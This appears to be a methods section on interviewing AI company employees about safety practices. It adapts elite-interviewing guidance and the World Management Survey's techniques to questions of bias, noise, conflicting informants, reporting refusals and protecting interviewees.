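Jeffrey Berry's *Validity and Reliability Issues in Elite Interviewing* (2002) warns that interviewees have no obligation to be objective and usually have something they want to get across. Berry recommends using several sources and asking interviewees to criticise their own case. For example, a researcher could ask the head of a safety team what the company's harshest internal critic would say about its testing, which is harder to answer with a prepared statement than "Is your testing good?"

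Current employees know what the company does now, but they may fear for their jobs or believe strongly in its mission. Former employees can often speak more freely. However, their knowledge goes out of date quickly in this industry, and some left after a dispute or now work for a competitor.

People who leave a company aren't always free to talk about it. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing a non-disparagement agreement and risking the equity they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would release former employees from these agreements. While such an agreement is in force, researchers can't treat a former employee's silence as a sign of satisfaction. A favourable interview is also weak evidence, because the same person wasn't free to give an unfavourable one.

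Confidentiality agreements restrict what interviewees can share, whether or not it flatters the company. Researchers shouldn't press anyone to break one. They can ask at the start which subjects are off limits, and record "not allowed to say" separately from "doesn't know". If four people at one company can discuss everything except the timing of safety tests, that is worth reporting, although it doesn't show that the tests were late.

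Current and former employees who own shares have a financial reason to protect the company's reputation. This matters more once the company is publicly traded, because bad news can lower the share price the same day. Employees of a listed company also have to be careful about sharing information that investors don't have yet. A researcher can ask whether an interviewee owns shares without asking how many. A shareholder's account can still be true, but criticism from a shareholder is more convincing than praise.

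It also matters who conducts the interviews. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and conducted 53 interviews. Employees reported large productivity gains, but some worried about losing technical skills and working less with colleagues, so employees will tell their employer some unflattering things. But the study covered the use of AI at work, not safety practices, and Anthropic decided what to ask and publish. An outside team would be freer to publish its findings but would find it much harder to get that many interviews.

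### How economists interviewed 732 manufacturers

The World Management Survey is the best model for interviewing companies systematically. Its method comes from *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2007), which measured how well companies were managed. Managers asked about this are tempted to give the answer that sounds best.

In the summer of 2004, interviewers telephoned plant managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers: 290 in the United States, 156 in Germany, 151 in Britain and 135 in France. The calls lasted 50 minutes on average. The interviewers scored each company from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, such as how it tracked performance and how it decided promotions.

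The interviewers asked open questions, such as how promotion worked, rather than yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company promoted people by length of service. They then asked for examples until they had enough detail to give a score. One manager had asked for performance reports about eight months earlier, had them printed for a week until output recovered, and hadn't looked at any since. That scores a 1 under the scoring guide, but the same manager could have truthfully ticked "we track performance" on a yes-or-no form.

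Bloom and Van Reenen call the method double-blind. The managers didn't know they were being scored, so they couldn't aim for a high score. The interviewers got the companies' names and contact details but no financial information. The median company had 675 employees and rarely appeared in the business press, so an interviewer was unlikely to know whether it was doing well.

The interviewers got 54% of the companies they contacted to take part. They avoided the words "research" and "survey", which managers tend to associate with market research. They asked about the factory floor first and about pay and dismissals last. They also had written endorsements from Germany's central bank and the British Treasury. Above all, they were persistent, making a median of 6.4 contacts to arrange an interview.

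A written questionnaire did far worse in Germany, where it went to 35,000 establishments and 6% responded, according to the World Management Survey's *MOPS Country-Specific Data Information*. The two surveys covered different years and different kinds of workplace, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of telephoning. But it does suggest that researchers could get a higher response rate than the 23% the AI Agent Index got by email.

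The method also worked on a larger scale. In *Bossonomics?*, Bloom and Van Reenen (2008) report 6,000 interviews between 2004 and 2008, with a response rate of 45%.

### Checking the interviews

Bloom and Van Reenen tested for selective response by using company accounts to compare companies that took part with those that didn't. They found no systematic difference in performance, though respondents were larger and French companies were slightly less willing to take part. Companies that needed more contacts before agreeing didn't score significantly better or worse, which is some evidence that reluctant companies weren't hiding bad management. But they couldn't compare management at the companies that refused, because they hadn't interviewed anyone there.

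To find out how much a score depended on who was talking, Bloom and Van Reenen repeated the interview at 64 companies with a different interviewer and a different manager, typically at another plant. The correlation between the two scores was 0.734. If both interviews measure the same thing and their errors are unrelated, the correlation equals the share of the variation in scores that is real. About 27% would then be noise, close to the 25% they report, though some of that may reflect real differences between plants.

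For a single practice, the noise was 42%. This is the more relevant figure for an inventory of AI safety practices, because each entry is about one practice. Averaging the scores from several informants reduces the noise. If one interview has a noise share of *e*, the average of *k* interviews has a noise share of

*e* / (*e* + *k* × (1 − *e*))

With *e* at 42%, a second informant reduces the noise to 27%, a third to 19% and a fifth to 13%. The second interview helps the most, but the formula assumes that informants' errors are unrelated. Five employees who have read the same internal talking points may all give the same wrong answer, and interviewing a sixth who has read them won't correct it.

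The timing of the call and the manager's seniority affected the scores, which were highest for senior managers on Friday mornings and lowest for junior managers on Monday afternoons. Bloom and Van Reenen adjusted for these effects statistically. They also checked the scores against outside data and found that companies with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive.

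### What would work with AI developers

| Feature of the management survey | Use with AI developers |
|---|---|
| Open questions and recent examples | Easy to copy |
| A scoring guide written in advance | Easy to copy |
| A second interview with another employee | Feasible wherever two people agree to talk |
| Persistent calls and an official endorsement | Feasible, perhaps with backing from a government AI institute |
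| Interviewers who know nothing about the company's performance | Would fail with famous companies, but might work with small ones |
| Interviewees who don't know about the scoring | Unlikely to work, and hard to justify |
| Statistical adjustment for each interviewer's habits | Not feasible with 22 developers |
| Comparing the performance of companies that agree and refuse | Partly feasible, because few outside measures of safety exist |

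Researchers could also easily copy the way Bloom and Van Reenen chose whom to interview. Bloom and Van Reenen wanted plant managers because they were senior enough to have an overview but still close to daily operations. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be the person who runs safety tests for one product. A vice-president of policy may know the rules well but not know whether last month's tests followed them.

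Blinding the interviewers would fail at OpenAI or Google because anyone qualified to ask about AI safety has already read about these companies and probably has an opinion. A partial solution is for the team to remove the names of the company, its products and its employees from the transcript, then have a second person score it. The team should also ask that person to guess the company, since guesses that are usually right would show that the transcript wasn't blind.

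Small agent developers are better candidates for interviews, since an interviewer may never have heard of them. The management survey could adjust for how strictly each interviewer scored because interviewers averaged more than 50 interviews each. The AI Agent Index covers only 22 developers, too few for that adjustment, so it would be better to have the same two people score every interview.

Hiding the scoring from interviewees is harder to defend. Stanford University's ethics committee accepted it in the management survey because it was limited, temporary and necessary for unbiased answers, and because the data were confidential and posed no risk to the managers. The managers received an explanation afterwards. An inventory that publishes results under a company's name can't offer the same protection, and an employee who reveals a problem could lose their job. Researchers should tell interviewees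 in advance that their answers will be scored, but they can withhold the scoring guide until the interview is over to make the best answer harder to guess.

### When three informants disagree

Suppose researchers ask three people at the same developer whether safety tests finish before employees can use a new model. This hypothetical is plausible, since OpenAI has said that outside tests of GPT-5.5 ended after many employees had started using the model.

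| | Policy manager | Test engineer | Former researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Tests always finish first | One test of the latest model finished on 10 June, nine days late | Employees always got models before the tests were done |
| Period covered | Now | Now | Until 14 months ago |
| Source of knowledge | Helped write the policy | Ran the test | Worked on two earlier models |
| Possible slant | Defends the company for a living | Unhappy about a rushed schedule | Left after a dispute |

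All three interviewees could be telling the truth as they know it. The policy manager describes a rule, the engineer describes one recent launch, and the former researcher describes two older launches. Counting their answers as votes would give a "no" by two to one, but would ignore these differences.

The researchers should go back to each interviewee and ask more specifically when each test of the latest model finished and when employees got access. If the policy manager has never seen the dates and the former researcher left before the model existed, only the engineer has direct knowledge. The engineer is also a current employee who takes a risk by contradicting the official account. Bleich and Pekkanen (2015) give similar reasons for trusting one interviewee over others, such as a central role in the events or a statement against the person's own interests.

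One witness can still be wrong, so the researchers ask whether the test report is dated and whether a colleague remembers the launch. They also ask what "employees can use it" means, and find that the engineer and the policy manager were using different definitions. A trial group of 200 employees got the model on 1 June and everyone else got it on 15 June, so a test that finished on 10 June was late under one definition and on time under the other.

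The inventory can now record that company policy requires tests before internal release, and that one test of the latest model finished after 200 employees had access but before the general release. It should list its sources as one person with direct knowledge and, if the researchers have seen it, a dated report. The former researcher's account belongs in the entries for the earlier models, marked as unconfirmed. If nobody can establish the dates, "accounts conflict" is a better entry than "yes" or "no".

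### Reporting who refused

A reader can't judge a set of interviews without knowing who turned the researchers down. Academic articles often leave this out. *Elite Interviewing in Political Science* (Tuncel, 2026) examined 145 articles published in 13 leading journals between 2000 and 2023. About 71% didn't explain how they had recruited interviewees, 26% didn't give the number of interviews, and only 10% published their questions.

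Bleich and Pekkanen proposed a remedy in a 2013 book chapter and restated it in 2015. Under their proposal, researchers list the people they want to interview before they start. They then publish a table that shows who agreed, who refused and who never replied, and whether each person was on the original list or came from a referral. The table also gives the length and format of each interview and how it was recorded.

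Their example is an imaginary study of how Germany dealt with far-right parties. Its table lists 19 people, of whom ten gave interviews, three refused, five never replied and one wasn't approached. The table shows that the ten include no far-right politicians or constitutional judges, which readers couldn't tell if the study reported only the number of interviews.

They also want researchers to report saturation, the point at which new interviews stop producing new information. This can be misleading. In their own example, overall saturation is rated "high" although two of the five groups gave no interviews. At an AI company, interviews could stop producing new information simply because the press office has prepared everyone to give similar answers. Researchers should report saturation separately for each company, and for current and former employees.

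The same rules would make a study of AI developers much easier to interpret. Interviews with 18 people are less likely to represent the industry if the team approached 90, of whom 30 refused and 42 never replied, and if 14 of the 18 came from the same two companies. The team should count refusals by employees separately from refusals by companies. It should also report how many people agreed and then withdrew, since a lawyer or manager may have intervened.

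### Protecting the people who talk

Full reporting can expose the people it describes. According to Tuncel, 70% of the articles kept interviewees anonymous, but leaving out a name may not be enough at an AI company. Suppose ten of a developer's 40 safety staff left last year, three of those ten ran tests, and only one of the three worked on the latest model. Colleagues could then identify that person from the description "a former tester of the latest model who left last year".

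Bleich and Pekkanen include interview dates and referrals in their table, which could help an employer work out who talked, but they accept that researchers may have to withhold some details to protect people. A team studying AI developers could publish totals for each company and put the remaining details in broad groups such as "current technical staff". If a company has only one interviewee in a group, the team should merge that group with another or leave the company's name out. An independent reviewer who has promised confidentiality could check the full list against the published totals.

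What an interviewee says can identify them as easily as their job title. If only four people attended a meeting, quoting what was said there narrows the possible sources to those four. Before publication, researchers should show interviewees the passages based on their accounts and ask whether anything could identify them. Researchers can then change a date to a season or drop a quotation, but they shouldn't let interviewees rewrite unwelcome findings. It is safer still to use the interview to find a document that others can also see, and cite that document.

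Researchers should contact employees through the employees' personal accounts and devices, since employers can often monitor work ones. They should keep names separate from notes, avoid recordings when written notes are enough, and delete what they no longer need. They also shouldn't promise more confidentiality than they can provide, because a court may order them to hand over what they have kept.

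Whistleblower laws offer only partial protection. California's SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. Employees shouldn't assume that it also covers telling an academic how a review board works. Researchers should explain this before the interview, suggest independent legal advice to anyone bound by a confidentiality agreement, and let people withdraw their accounts until publication.
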